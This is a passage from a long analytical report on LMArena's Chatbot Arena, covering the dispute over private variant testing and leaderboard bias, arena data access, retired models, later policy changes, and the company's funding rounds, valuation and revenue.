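Real variants differ, however. A laboratory near the end of a project usually has several candidates trained with different data or settings, and voters may really prefer one of them. In that case, the highest score reflects that preference as well as luck, and the advantage due to preference will persist in new votes.

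An example in the paper can be used to separate real superiority from luck. It has 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, for a standard error of 6.3 points, and the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Singh and colleagues put the expected gain at about 56 points, using a shortcut formula that overestimates it for numbers of this size. The exact calculation gives about 47 points, of which roughly 43 reflect voters' real preference and about 4 are luck.

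The paper's argument is weakest where it treats the whole gain as a bias that never fully disappears. If voters prefer a variant by 43 points, its score should be 43 points higher. LMArena argued much the same in its reply, saying that any sizeable gain has to come from a better model and that a good benchmark should help people find the best one.

But even a correct score can come from an unequal contest. If a laboratory's variants average 1200, again with a standard deviation of 20, and it publishes the best of ten, it can expect a score of about 1231. A laboratory with better variants, averaging 1215, that enters only one can expect 1215 and the lower rank. It may have a stronger variant that it never identified because it didn't test the others with voters. The voters' favorite is also only the best model for the kinds of tasks they vote on, and Meta itself chose to release a different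 version of Maverick from the one they favored.

### One hundred points, fifty or eleven

The dispute was most heated over the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues wrote in their summary of findings that testing just ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation. In their appendix, they wrote that the same simulation produced a gain of 50 points from 20 variants.

A gain of 100 points from ten variants and a gain of 50 from twenty can't come from the same simulation, because more variants should bring a larger gain. The first requires a standard deviation of about 65 points among the variants, and the second requires about 27. LMArena complained that Singh and colleagues had picked this spread arbitrarily and that the spread determined the answer, rather than anything about the site. That criticism is right. The figure of 100 was not based on any measurement,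 and Singh and colleagues did not repeat it in the text of their NeurIPS slides.

LMArena estimated the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as more votes arrived. The paper's appendix gives 17.7 points for identical variants under the same conditions, but it uses the shortcut again, and the exact factor lowers the figure to about 14. The two sides were therefore only a few points apart on the contribution of luck. They disagreed because Singh and colleagues counted the gain from real differences between variants and LMArena did not.

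Even 11 points can decide who gets to announce first place.

### The test with two identical models

The study's only direct evidence from live voting came from two experiments in March 2025. In the first, Cohere entered the same model, Aya Vision 8B, twice under different code names without telling LMArena that the copies were identical. It limited the test to two copies to avoid wasting volunteers' time. In the second, Cohere entered two variants of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both final candidates that did well on different benchmarks.

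| Pair | Lower score | Higher score | Gap | Models in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Vision 8B, identical copies | 1052 (±21/22) | 1069 (±19/23) | 17 | 4 |
| Aya Vision 32B, different variants | 1059 (±18/23) | 1097 (±29/25) | 38 | 9 |

The figures in brackets are the margins on either side of each score. The first version of the paper left them out, and LMArena objected, saying it had supplied them. In its reply, LMArena gave slightly different values for the first pair, 1069 (±27) and 1054 (±18/22), and pointed out that the intervals overlap. A revision of the paper dated 12 May added margins.

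LMArena is right about the identical copies. If the margins are the usual 95% intervals, two equal models would differ by 17 points or more in about one pair out of four. But these copies were identical by design, and four other models still ranked between them. A provider could have published the higher-scoring copy and moved past those four models without improving its own. On average, the better of two such copies scores about 6 points higher than a single entry would, so the 17-point gap overstates the typical gain.

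The second pair's intervals also overlap, but only at the edges, and overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equal. Chance alone would produce a gap of 38 points or more only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring variant. Cohere could not have known which one that was without the test. One pair is too few to show how large such gains usually are. The study has no figures for Meta's variants, whose scores only Meta and LMArena could see.

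### Who receives the users' questions

A provider that runs its own model sees every question the model receives in battles, which gives it a free sample of what voters will ask next. If another company hosted the model, the provider could request only 20% of the data from its battles. Singh and colleagues used the number of battles involving each provider's models to estimate its share of the data. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while all 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.8%.

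LMArena answered that the share of open models was 40.9%, not 8.8%. The two sides used different definitions. The study counted only models with permissive licenses, such as Apache 2.0, as "open source". It classed Llama and Google's Gemma, whose licenses carry more conditions, as open-weight. The study's two open categories add up to 38.5%, close to LMArena's figure. They contained about half of all the models, so open models did receive less than an equal share, but the gap was much smaller than 8.8% suggests.

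Access to the data differed far more between rich and poor laboratories than between open and closed models. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the data, 68 times as much as leading academic and nonprofit laboratories such as Stanford and the Allen Institute.

Private variants explain part of this, because each one receives its own prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. The site also showed some models much more often than others. On 28 February 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 battles that the program collected, and on 31 January Google's "enigma" appeared in 52 of 152. The highest figure for Reka, a small startup, was 5 of 151.

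LMArena did not deny this, and said its published policy was to show the best models more often, regardless of who made them. According to the paper's appendix, the policy also favored new models, and GPT-4.5 was a day old when the program recorded it. Comparing providers' highest days also exaggerates the difference a little, for the same reason that the best of 27 scores is inflated. A provider with many models, each observed on many days in samples of 100 to 200 battles, has more chances of an unusually high count. That can't explain a tenfold difference, but the averages would have been a better guide.

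### What a laboratory can learn from the data

Data from the site is an advantage only if later questions resemble earlier ones, and Cohere's records suggest that many do. Among 197,217 single-question conversations from November 2024 to April 2025, about 20% repeated an earlier prompt exactly or almost exactly, and in March 2025 the figure was 26.5%. In January, 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word.

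To test the effect of training on such data, Singh and colleagues trained one of Cohere's 7-billion-parameter base models three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from the site's battles. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a static benchmark of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena's users, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
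|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The 112% in the paper's abstract is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. The training brought no improvement on MMLU, the academic test, which the authors took as a sign that the model had adapted to the leaderboard rather than improved in general.

LMArena objected that ArenaHard, which has fixed questions and no human voters, is not the Arena. "The Leaderboard Illusion" had relied on a reported correlation of 98.6% between the two rankings, but that figure describes models in general. It is weak evidence about a model trained on data from the same source as the test, since such training could raise one score much more than the other. The paper's NeurIPS abstract specifies that the gain was on ArenaHard, so the authors evidently accepted the correction.

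Another gap in the experiment got less attention. The arena examples replaced instruction-following, multilingual, mathematics and coding data, and the authors didn't test real conversations from another chatbot, which might have helped just as much. MMLU can't settle the matter, because it tests knowledge and barely tests how well a model writes a helpful answer. The experiment does show that a modest amount of arena data, used without much care, can greatly improve a small model's answers to the kind of question the site's users ask. The authors were guessing about whether any large laboratory had trained on the data in this way.

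### Models that disappeared

The site has to retire older models eventually, since they take up places in battles that could go to new ones. Singh and colleagues found 47 models listed as retired in the project's public code. By their count, however, 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025, and they called these "silently deprecated".

The total of 205 seems to include models that were on the official list of retired models. According to the paper, 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of open ones were either officially retired or inactive, and applying these percentages to the number of models in each group gives 205. If all 47 officially retired models were among them, 158 were removed without notice, which is still most of the models ever listed.

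"The Leaderboard Illusion" gives two reasons why retiring models could distort the scores of those that remain, and both concern the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model. The first is that the mix of questions changes over time. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model keeps a score based on the old mix, and its old battles continue to influence other models' scores.

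"The Leaderboard Illusion" simulated the effect of retiring a model, using four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. The first 1,000 battles were mostly on the first task, and the next 1,000 shifted toward the second. When D stayed in for all the battles, the calculation recovered the right order. When D was retired halfway, the calculation ranked A and D too low and B and C too high.

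The other reason is that uneven retirement can leave groups of models with too few battles between them. In a second simulation, with seven models, the ranking matched their true strengths when any two models could battle, but was wrong when most pairs could not.

Both simulations show what can happen. The authors invented the win rates, and a reversal from 90% to 20% is much more drastic than one would expect between two real models. The authors did not show that any particular rank on the leaderboard was wrong for this reason. In its reply, LMArena did not dispute the count of retired models and promised to mark them clearly.

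### The rules since then

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations, which they called urgent. By October 2026 Arena had fully adopted one of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, with no retraction | Not adopted. Arena gives the results to the provider privately, and the provider can withdraw a variant early |
| Cap the number of private variants, for example at three at a time | Not adopted. Providers can test several, within the system's capacity |
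| Retire equal proportions of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted. Arena gives examples of reasons for retiring a model but no quotas |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Partly. Public models usually have an equal chance, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Adopted |

According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the list of retired models dates from 15 June 2025. The company first stated explicitly in that policy that every provider could test multiple variants.

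In its reply, LMArena proposed its own remedy for lucky scores. It would mark a score as "provisional" if the provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and remove the mark after 2,000 fresh votes. The version that Arena recorded in its changelog on 18 September 2025 uses the word "preliminary" and applies to any model that was tested privately, regardless of the number of tests. It is vaguer about when the mark is removed, requiring only "enough" fresh votes.

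Readers can see from the mark that luck may have inflated a score, but the mark does not correct the score. If Arena pools a model's 3,000 private votes with 2,000 public ones, three-fifths of the inflation from luck remains, and Arena does not state in its policy that it discards the private votes. Counting only votes cast after release would remove the inflation at once, but the score would take longer to stabilize.

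Arena's rules now cover what Meta did. A provider can have a score on the leaderboard up to two weeks before a model's public release, but it must confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it has tested the public version. Arena's policy dated 30 April 2026 still let providers choose the system prompt for tests of public models. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that can change a model's style considerably. The newer policy omits the provision about choosing one.

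LMArena has become less open about its data. In mid-2025 it promised that from 1 July it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, so that anyone could reproduce the rankings. Under its current policy, it promises to share only a fraction of those votes.

Providers with many variants also still have an advantage. Every battle must include at least one public model, but up to four battles in five can also include an unreleased one. Arena still shares conversations from these tests with the providers to help them improve their models, and the policy does not require it to publish how many variants each provider has tried.

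## The company, its seed round and its first paid product, April to December 2025

LMArena became a company during the dispute over Llama 4. In mid-April 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the founders had no financial backing yet. LMArena wrote in its announcement that it had not "fully worked out the business model" but expected AI developers, and other businesses that rely on AI, to want neutral evaluations. By the end of the year, it had raised $100 million from investors and was selling a product to laboratories whose models it ranked.

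### Who had paid for Chatbot Arena

For its first two years the project had no income of its own and ran on volunteers' time, university money and gifts. Its supporters, according to Zhang, included Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab, suppliers of computing power, and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed.

LMSYS, the group that started Chatbot Arena, takes donations of cash, graphics chips and cloud credits, which are prepaid time on a cloud company's computers. It became a nonprofit in September 2024, the same month Chatbot Arena moved to its own website, and now names 19 donors. Google is listed twice, through its cloud business and its data science site Kaggle. However, the list covers all of the group's projects and dates from after Chatbot Arena left, so some of the donors may never have supported it.

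Neither the founders nor the donors have published the size of the gifts or the project's budget. The main running cost is inference, the computing a model does to answer a prompt. Every battle requires two answers, and Zhang notes that the fees LMArena pays to model providers rise with use. In a December 2025 interview with Latent Space, Angelopoulos put traffic in the "mid tens of millions" of conversations a month. At 50 million a month, the yearly bill would be $6 million if the average conversation cost one cent and $60 million if it cost ten. Both prices are guesses, but even the lower total would be hard for a student project to cover with gifts.

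### Why the founders did not stay at Berkeley

Anjney Midha, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, found the team at Berkeley, gave it grants and set up a legal entity for it before the students had decided to start a business. Midha was also the founding chief executive, which the Latent Space host said few people knew. Angelopoulos called this a very aggressive investment move, because the students were free to walk away and leave Midha with nothing. Sequoia, another venture capital firm, also gave a grant. The founders had no announced backers in April, but Andreessen Horowitz had already paid some of their costs.

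Angelopoulos said that they had considered staying an academic project or becoming a nonprofit, but had concluded that neither would bring in enough resources. He told Quinn that without a company they would have been "resource-starved" and unable to hire the best people, and that the site would probably not have survived. Another reason, according to LMArena's announcement, was that some of the team had just graduated and wanted to keep working on the site.

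Staffing was a real problem because many of the students who had worked on Chatbot Arena returned to their own research after the paper of March 2024, and a university cannot easily employ a permanent team of engineers to run a consumer website. The case against a nonprofit is harder to judge, since the founders have not described any attempt to raise money for one. LMSYS has continued as a charity, and the French government runs compar:IA, a similar project that collects people's preferences between models in French. However, LMSYS's *Donations* explains that the group needs many different donors to keep its status as a public charity. A nonprofit arena would therefore have found it difficult to rely on one very large gift.

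### The $100 million seed round

On 21 May 2025, LMArena (2025) announced $100 million in seed funding. Andreessen Horowitz and UC Investments led the round, and Lightspeed, Laude Ventures, Felicis, Kleiner Perkins and The House Fund also invested. SiliconANGLE's *LMArena raises $100M at $600M valuation to expand AI benchmarking platform* (2025) called it one of the largest seed rounds in AI to date.

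Bloomberg Law's *Group Behind Chatbot Arena Raises Funds for $600 Million Startup* (2025) attributed the $600 million valuation to people familiar with the deal. The company left the figure out of its blog post about the round. The investors bought a sixth of the company if the figure includes the new money, or a seventh if it doesn't. The University of California, through UC Investments, acquired a stake in a business that grew out of one of its laboratories.

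LMArena had no revenue, so the investors were paying for what they thought it could become. Midha (2025) described the most ambitious possibility in *Investing in LMArena*, arguing that more models would attract more users, whose preferences would attract more models, and that the resulting data would make LMArena a neutral judge of whether AI is reliable. Midha hoped "Arena-tested" would become a seal of approval, and imagined hospitals and courts trusting AI as a result. The plans included private arenas for regulated industries, which Midha said were already piloting them, and tools for building continuous testing into other companies' software.

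In its post, LMArena quoted Bucky Moore of Lightspeed, who valued the company's running record of how models perform with real users because leading laboratories already relied on it to improve their products.

In May 2025, Moore's argument had better support than Midha's. Laboratories had been bringing unreleased models to the site for more than a year, which showed that they wanted the votes. Midha's argument also required inferring what a hospital can rely on from what users prefer, but a patient's preference for one of two diagnoses doesn't show that the diagnosis is correct. Midha did list "maintaining neutrality under commercial pressure" among the company's substantial challenges.

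The founders had more money than they expected to need right away. Angelopoulos told Latent Space that the extra money would let them make another bet if the first one failed. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $100M to become the people's voice* (2025), a summary of a June interview, says that most of the money was for the core site and for attracting users. It paid for inference, staff, an office in San Francisco and a new website. The old website used Gradio, a toolkit for putting models online quickly. The site had reached a million monthly users with Gradio, but the toolkit made it hard to add features.

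### What the founders promised

In April 2025, LMArena wrote that its leaderboard would never be biased for or against any provider. In its May post about the seed round, it promised an open site, published rules for the leaderboard and no exclusive arrangements, and wrote that commercial success should never come at the expense of users' trust or good science. When it launched its paid service in September, it added that the leaderboard would always be free to read and that it would rate every publicly released model by the same method, regardless of commercial interest.

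Angelopoulos told Latent Space that a provider can't pay to get a model onto the public leaderboard or to have a bad score taken off. He called the leaderboard both a charity and a loss leader, a product that a business gives away to bring in customers for something else. Those descriptions are hard to reconcile, but both imply that the company earns almost nothing from the leaderboard directly. When the interviewer pointed out that not every preview model would appear, Angelopoulos replied that nobody cares about the scores of models that were never released. His reply did not address the Cohere researchers' objection to publishing only the best of many private variants.

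Outsiders can check some of these promises, such as free access to the leaderboard, but others are too vague to test. In September LMArena promised to reserve a "sizable portion" of its model selection for public and open-source models, without giving a percentage, and to keep "key datasets" public, without naming them. Zhang reports that the company commits to releasing up to 20% of its preference data and keeps the rest as an asset for its commercial products.

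### What a customer of AI Evaluations gets

LMArena launched its paid service, AI Evaluations, on 16 September 2025, according to TestingCatalog's *LMArena launches AI Evaluations for enterprises and teams*. In practice the service began earlier, with LMArena's tests of unreleased models. Sacra's analyst profile, *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, puts LMArena's revenue before incorporation at zero, so AI Evaluations charged laboratories for tests they had been getting free, with more analysis and firmer deadlines.

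Customers start by emailing the company, since LMArena's launch post, *New Product*, gives an email address but no prices. A laboratory then supplies a model, which may be unreleased, and LMArena enters it in battles under a code name. LMArena says it evaluates public and unreleased models by the same method. Other businesses can use the service to compare models on the kinds of tasks they need done.

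The customer receives an analysis of the model's strengths, weaknesses and tradeoffs, and a representative sample of the feedback behind it so its staff can check the conclusions. LMArena also signs a service-level agreement that commits it to delivering results on time. The launch post doesn't say how long an evaluation takes or what LMArena owes a customer if it is late.

Sacra reports that customers pay according to the number of battles, votes and prompts they use. Halving the margin of error on the gap between two candidates takes four times as many battles, so it costs four times as much unless LMArena discounts for volume. Laboratories also pay more when they test more candidates, so the company earns more from the heavy private testing that its critics wanted to limit. LMArena offers flexible pricing to nonprofits and developers of open-weight models, which may narrow the gap between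 rich and poor laboratories, but it has not published those terms either.

Roof and Drew name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers. Zhang adds Anthropic and Meta, but counts companies that use the site for public rankings or private tests, which does not show that they pay. Sacra infers from how fast revenue grew that most of it came from a few large laboratories and businesses. That seems likely, because a business choosing among released models can read the leaderboard for free, while a laboratory that wants the public's opinion of an unreleased model has to arrange a test.

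The service was much narrower than the plans Midha had described in May. The launch post offered evaluations by the site's own users and didn't mention private arenas. In December, Angelopoulos said there was obviously a need for an API, which would let other companies' software use LMArena directly, but that a startup should do one thing well.

### Free models in exchange for prompts and votes

AI Evaluations depends on votes from unpaid users. In mid-2025, LMArena argued that not paying them improved the votes, because they came from real interest. Angelopoulos, one of its founders, had described users' motives more bluntly in a 2024 interview with Latent Space, saying that people "came to use free LLM inference". Free access is a form of compensation, since the newest models often require a subscription and LMArena sometimes offered models that were not available anywhere else.

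In return, the company learns which answers people prefer from their votes, and what they want from an AI model from their prompts. It collects prompts even from people who only chat with a model of their choice. Angelopoulos had considered giving free use only to people who took part in battles, but thought that would fail. He preferred to attract many people with the free models and have some of them stay to vote.

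The business is attractive because, by a rough estimate, votes from users cost far less than judgments from hired experts. The graduate students who checked votes for the 2024 paper needed about four minutes for each battle, which would cost $2 at an assumed wage of $30 an hour. If LMArena pays one cent for a conversation and gets one vote from every five, a vote costs it five cents. At ten cents a conversation, a vote costs 50 cents. The students judged more carefully, but they were judging answers to other people's questions, and a user who needs a letter to a landlord knows better than any hired expert whether it will do.

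Angelopoulos made a similar point about Artificial Analysis, a rival testing firm whose video comparisons use clips made in advance. He doubted that many people would care about videos they had not asked for, though voters there don't have to wait and the interviewer liked learning from other people's prompts.

LMArena pays the largest laboratories, such as OpenAI and Google, for their models' answers and charges them for analyses of how users judged the models. If prices for access rise, the free site becomes more expensive to run, and the company can't cut it back without losing votes that it needs for the analyses.

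Users also give up some control over what they type. LMArena says it never shares personal information, only prompts and votes, which it may publish for research. But a prompt can contain personal information. The letter about the broken boiler might include the tenant's name and address, and LMArena doesn't explain in its post how it would remove them.

Other companies can offer users the same exchange. On 22 September 2025, six days after AI Evaluations launched, the data-labeling company Scale AI opened a rival ranking, SEAL Showdown. Bloomberg Law's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) quoted Janie Gu, a Scale product manager, as saying that contributors were unpaid and saw free access to expensive models as a perk. Scale had built its business on paying people for each labeling task, so its decision to copy LMArena's unpaid approach suggests that the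 exchange works. It also means that LMArena has to rely on its audience and reputation for protection from competitors.

### How much the site grew in 2025

The company's audience grew about fivefold during the year, though its published figures mix several measures.

| Date | People per month | Votes | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | More than 1 million visitors | More than 3 million in total | Not reported |
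| September 2025 | More than 3 million users | More than 2 million a month | More than 250 million in total |
| December 2025 | 5 to 6 million users | Not reported | "Mid tens of millions" a month |
| January 2026 | More than 5 million users | 50 million since May 2025 | 60 million a month |

Zhang supplied the April figures, and the rest come from the company or from Angelopoulos, who warned that his were off the cuff. The growth in users is plausible because the separate counts rise steadily. Sacra also reports that monthly users grew from 800,000 to more than 5 million within a year, across 150 countries.

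The other two columns are less consistent. In December, Angelopoulos repeated the total of 250 million conversations that the company had first published almost three months earlier. At 40 million a month, the total would have reached about 350 million by then. He was probably quoting an old number. If so, users voted perhaps once in every seven or eight conversations, rather than the once in five calculated from the old total.

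The vote counts are harder to explain. At 2 million a month, users would have cast about 8 million votes from late May to mid-September. To reach 50 million by early January, they would then have needed to cast more than 11 million a month, although the number of users less than doubled. Either "more than 2 million" was a large understatement or the company changed what it counted as a vote. Zhang's total of 3.5 million votes as of September doesn't fit either number and is probably out of date.

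In August 2025, Google tested an image model on the site under the code name Nano Banana. It later released the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. newscontroller's *The battle of the LLMs* (2025), a repost of a Business Insider interview, describes the jump in traffic that followed the test. Angelopoulos counted the jump among the site's lucky moments and warned that users who arrive this way can leave just as easily. He said people stayed because they could log in and find their old conversations. By December, about half of the users were logged in.

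### From chat to other kinds of work

LMArena also extended the battle to tasks that users can't judge from text alone. In WebDev Arena, which opened in December 2024, a user describes an application, such as a calculator or a to-do list, and two models build it. The user tries both in the browser before voting. WebDev Arena had collected more than 80,000 votes by March 2025. Search Arena, for models that search the web, opened that month. It gives both models' citations the same format, since a distinctive style could reveal which company made the model. By April it had 7,000 votes on 11 models.

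RepoChat Arena, released in November 2024, lets programmers submit a link to a code repository and ask for a review or a new feature. By February 2025 it had hosted 12,000 conversations but received only 4,800 votes. Code Arena, which LMArena introduced on 12 November 2025, went further than WebDev Arena by testing models that build and debug an application over many steps. Berkeley graduate students had built an early video arena by June 2025, when Angelopoulos said the leading video models still differed so much in quality that blind comparison was difficult. In December, Latent Space still listed video as coming soon.

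By the end of 2025 the company was also classifying its users by profession. Its surveys and analysis of prompts suggested that a quarter of them worked in software and less than 10% in each of medicine, law, finance and creative marketing. LMArena published separate rankings for such fields. Angelopoulos acknowledged that surveys are biased toward the people who choose to answer them.

These rankings need a very large audience. If lawyers cast 1% of 2 million monthly votes, the legal ranking gets 20,000 votes a month. Each vote compares two models, so with 50 models, each gets about 800 votes. After a month, the margin of error would still be more than 20 points either way, too wide to separate most of the leading models. With the million monthly visitors it had in April 2025, LMArena would have needed several times as long to collect as many votes.

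## The $150 million round and its price, January 2026

All seven investors from LMArena's seed round bought more shares in the Series A, and one new investor, LDVP, joined them. LMArena (2026) named Felicis and UC Investments as joint leaders, followed by Andreessen Horowitz, The House Fund, Kleiner Perkins, Lightspeed Venture Partners, Laude Ventures and LDVP. LDVP is short for LDV Partners, a firm of ten people or fewer that mostly backs young software and AI companies, according to Fundable's directory page *LDV Partners*.

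Andreessen Horowitz had led the seed round with UC Investments, and Felicis had participated. In January, Felicis led with UC Investments, and Andreessen Horowitz participated. Felicis partner Peter Deng also joined LMArena's board as an observer, as Senkut, Deng and colleagues announced in the firm's post about the deal, *Benchmarking and Advancing the Progress of All AI Models*. An observer attends board meetings and usually receives the same papers as the directors, but can't vote.

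The Information pointed out that both leaders already owned shares, which affects how strong the price is as evidence of LMArena's value. When a new investor leads a round, a firm with no previous stake has examined the company and agreed to pay the price. The firms that negotiated this price held shares that rose in value with it. But they were also buying at that price, so inflating it would have cost them money, and after seven months as shareholders they probably knew the company's accounts better than an outsider would. LMArena did not say in its announcement whether any other firm had offered to lead.

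LMArena said it would spend the money on running the site, research and hiring technical staff. The Information reported that part of it would pay for the computing power to run the models LMArena evaluates for customers, and Felicis also expected new consumer products. None of them said how much would go to each use.

LMArena doesn't seem to have been short of cash. It had raised $100 million in May 2025, and it wrote in its blog post that strong revenue growth had given it "the opportunity to raise money" and move faster. If each conversation cost ten cents, which is a guess, 60 million conversations a month would cost $72 million a year. The new money would then cover about two years of conversations, not including salaries.

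LMArena did not disclose how much each investor paid, the price or number of shares, who can vote on its board, or whether any founder or employee sold shares in the round. It also gave no figures for costs, profit or loss.

### The University of California as an owner

UC Investments is the office that invests the University of California's money and its employees' retirement savings. At the end of 2025 it managed $213.5 billion, according to its *Review of Third Quarter 2025–26 Fiscal Year Performance* (2026). This consisted of $119.5 billion in the pension, $47.8 billion in employees' individual retirement accounts, $33.2 billion in the endowment, and $13 billion in working capital, which campuses keep for day-to-day expenses.

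LMArena did not say which pool of money bought its shares. The pension and the university's General Endowment Pool are the most likely. Together they held about $19 billion of the office's $20 billion in private equity (stakes in companies that don't trade on a stock exchange) in June 2025, according to figures in UC Investments' *2024–2025 annual report*.

The stake is tiny for an investor the size of UC Investments. If it paid for half of the Series A, it spent $75 million, or about 35 cents of every $1,000 it manages. A total loss would barely affect anyone's pension, and a tenfold gain would add only a third of one percent to its assets.

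The investment is more notable because LMArena came out of one of the university's own laboratories. From 1989 until 2014, the university barred itself from investing directly in its spinouts, Global Venturing reported. It feared that such investments would look like favoritism toward certain faculty members, according to a student newspaper report quoted by the UCLA Faculty Association (2014). The association was skeptical of the policy change and wrote that one could "think of things that could go wrong".

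When the ban ended, the University of California planned an independent fund of up to $250 million, with its own managers handling the investments day to day. Park (2014) reported in *UC to invest $250M in companies that commercialize University research* that the university still had to work out how to prevent conflicts of interest. Two years later, Fortune (2016) described the same initiative as a plan to put $25 million into small local funds. One of them, The House Fund, received no more than $3 million and later invested in LMArena. The university may therefore indirectly own a little more of LMArena, though the 2016 money may have gone into a different House Fund portfolio from the one that holds the shares.

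UC Investments had become bolder by 2025, and it led both of LMArena's rounds under its own name. In its annual report, it called the university's research a "steady source of high-quality investment opportunities". Its chief investment officer, Jagdeep Singh Bachher, said in the seed round's press release, carried by Venture Capital Access Online, that supporting innovation from laboratories such as Berkeley's was essential to building technology that serves the public.

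A stake lets the university's pensioners and students share in the profits of work that Berkeley helped to pay for. But the old worry about favoritism applies directly here, because co-founder Ion Stoica is a Berkeley professor. The UC Regents' *Regents Policy 6104* (2005) bars members of the university's governing board and their advisers from recommending investments to Bachher's office if they have a financial interest in them, but it doesn't address a professor's own company. There is no sign that anyone at Berkeley influenced the decision. The other investors' willingness to join is some protection against overpaying as a favor, though it would be better protection if more of them had been new.

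In March 2026, according to minutes published by the UC Regents (2026), a board member named Hernandez asked whether the university risked investing too much in AI. Bachher stressed patience, replying that anyone who sold Amazon's shares too early had missed its growth. He added that AI was also a risk to some of the university's other holdings, since it had already reduced the value of software and car insurance companies. His office had been warier of fashionable investments in its annual report, recommending the sale of some of an asset once its popularity had driven the price up sharply.

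### What happened to the value of a share

LMArena's valuation rose from the $600 million that Bloomberg Law had reported in May to $1.7 billion, or 2.8 times as much. Existing shares gained less, because $150 million of the new valuation was the cash that investors had just put in.

Suppose LMArena had 100 million shares after the seed round. (The real number isn't public.) At a valuation of $600 million, each share was worth $6. In the Series A, investors valued those 100 million shares at $1.55 billion, or $15.50 each. Their $150 million bought about 9.7 million new shares, which brought the total to 109.7 million shares and the valuation to $1.7 billion.

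Investors in the new round therefore bought 8.8% of the company, and the share price rose to about 2.6 times its level in the seed round. The shares sold in the seed round fell from 16.7% to 15.2% of the company because there were more shares, but their value rose from $100 million to about $258 million. The seed investors also bought most or all of the new shares, depending on how much LDVP took. Together they could own as much as 24% of LMArena, for which they would have paid $250 million.

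This calculation assumes that the $600 million included the seed money, that all $150 million went to the company in exchange for new shares, and that LMArena issued no other shares between the rounds. Other assumptions give different results:

| Assumption | Seed shares' part of the company after the Series A | Rise in the price of a seed share |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 15.2% | 2.6 times |
| LMArena also set aside 5% of the company for future employees | 14.4% | 2.4 times |
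| The $600 million did not include the seed money | 13.0% | 2.2 times |

LMArena's wording suggests that the $600 million valuation included the seed money. It described the new valuation as nearly triple the one "following its seed round", and $1.7 billion is 2.8 times $600 million but only 2.4 times $700 million. LMArena may also have set aside more shares for employees, as growing companies often do just before a round. Those shares would dilute the existing owners but not the new investors, so 2.6 times is best read as an upper limit. The limit would be slightly higher if investors had bought some shares from founders or employees, because LMArena would then have issued fewer new ones.

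A valuation also treats every share as equally valuable, which is rarely true of a startup. Venture investors normally buy preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back in a sale before founders and employees receive anything. If a buyer later paid $850 million for LMArena, half the January valuation, the Series A investors' 8.8% stake would be worth $75 million, but with the usual preference they could take back their $150 million instead. This protection makes it easier for investors to accept a high share price, and multiplying that price by the total number of shares overstates what ordinary shares are worth. LMArena hasn't published the round's terms, so outsiders can't tell how large the overstatement is.

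### The audience behind the price

The $1.7 billion valuation works out to about $340 for each of the 5 million people who used the site in a month. These users averaged twelve conversations each that month, but few conversations led to a vote. Senkut and colleagues counted more than 4 million comparisons a month, or roughly one for every fifteen conversations and less than one per user. The rate calculated from LMArena's own vote total is much higher.

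At 4 million votes a month, users would have cast only about 30 million of the 50 million votes that LMArena reported since the seed round, and presumably fewer, because the site had fewer users in the summer. Felicis's monthly figure may leave out some of the categories in LMArena's total, which covers text, images, video, search and web development.

The growth figures also differ. LMArena wrote that its community had grown "by over 25x" in a year, but did not explain what it had counted. Sacra's figures for monthly users show a little over sixfold growth. Both sources show rapid growth, but a buyer who valued the company by its votes would reach very different valuations depending on whose numbers they used.

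The company also reported more than 400 new model evaluations since May and 145,000 battles released as open data. Those battles are about 0.3% of the 50 million votes. Investors were paying partly for the unpublished votes, because competitors can't copy them.

### How much LMArena was earning

The only measure of income in the announcement was an "annualized consumption run rate" of more than $30 million in December 2025, or about $2.5 million for the month. The valuation was about 57 times that run rate.

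The word "consumption" refers to how much of the service customers used, which can differ from what they paid if, for instance, some of them were using free credits. LMArena did not explain its calculation. Latent Space described the same $2.5 million as "MRR", or monthly recurring revenue, a term that usually applies to subscriptions. LMArena's income was less secure than subscription revenue, because a laboratory that paid for tests of five models in December might have no new model to test in January.

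Senkut and colleagues at Felicis gave a different figure, writing that the company was "on track to exceed $25M in revenue by year-end". Taken literally, this means that LMArena would earn more than $25 million during 2025, which is almost impossible to reconcile with the December figure. AI Evaluations launched on 16 September, so the company would have needed to average $7.1 million a month for the remaining three and a half months, nearly three times what the run rate implies for December.

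The $25 million was probably another run rate. Sales of AI Evaluations since September would have totaled less than $9 million even if every month had matched December. If they had risen steadily from zero to $2.5 million a month, they would have totaled about $4.4 million, and the valuation would have been nearly 390 times that amount. LMArena may have had some income before September, but it called AI Evaluations its first commercial product.

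Felicis appears to have written most of the post in late 2025, since it describes the seed round as "earlier this year". Investors may have agreed on the price at about the same time, when they expected a run rate of $25 million. In that case, they accepted a price of 68 times that run rate, and the multiple fell to 57 because December exceeded the forecast.

Sacra suspects that most of the income came from a few large customers. If so, losing one would matter a great deal at such a high multiple. For example, if five laboratories each accounted for a fifth of the run rate, losing one would remove $6 million a year, which supported about $340 million of the valuation.

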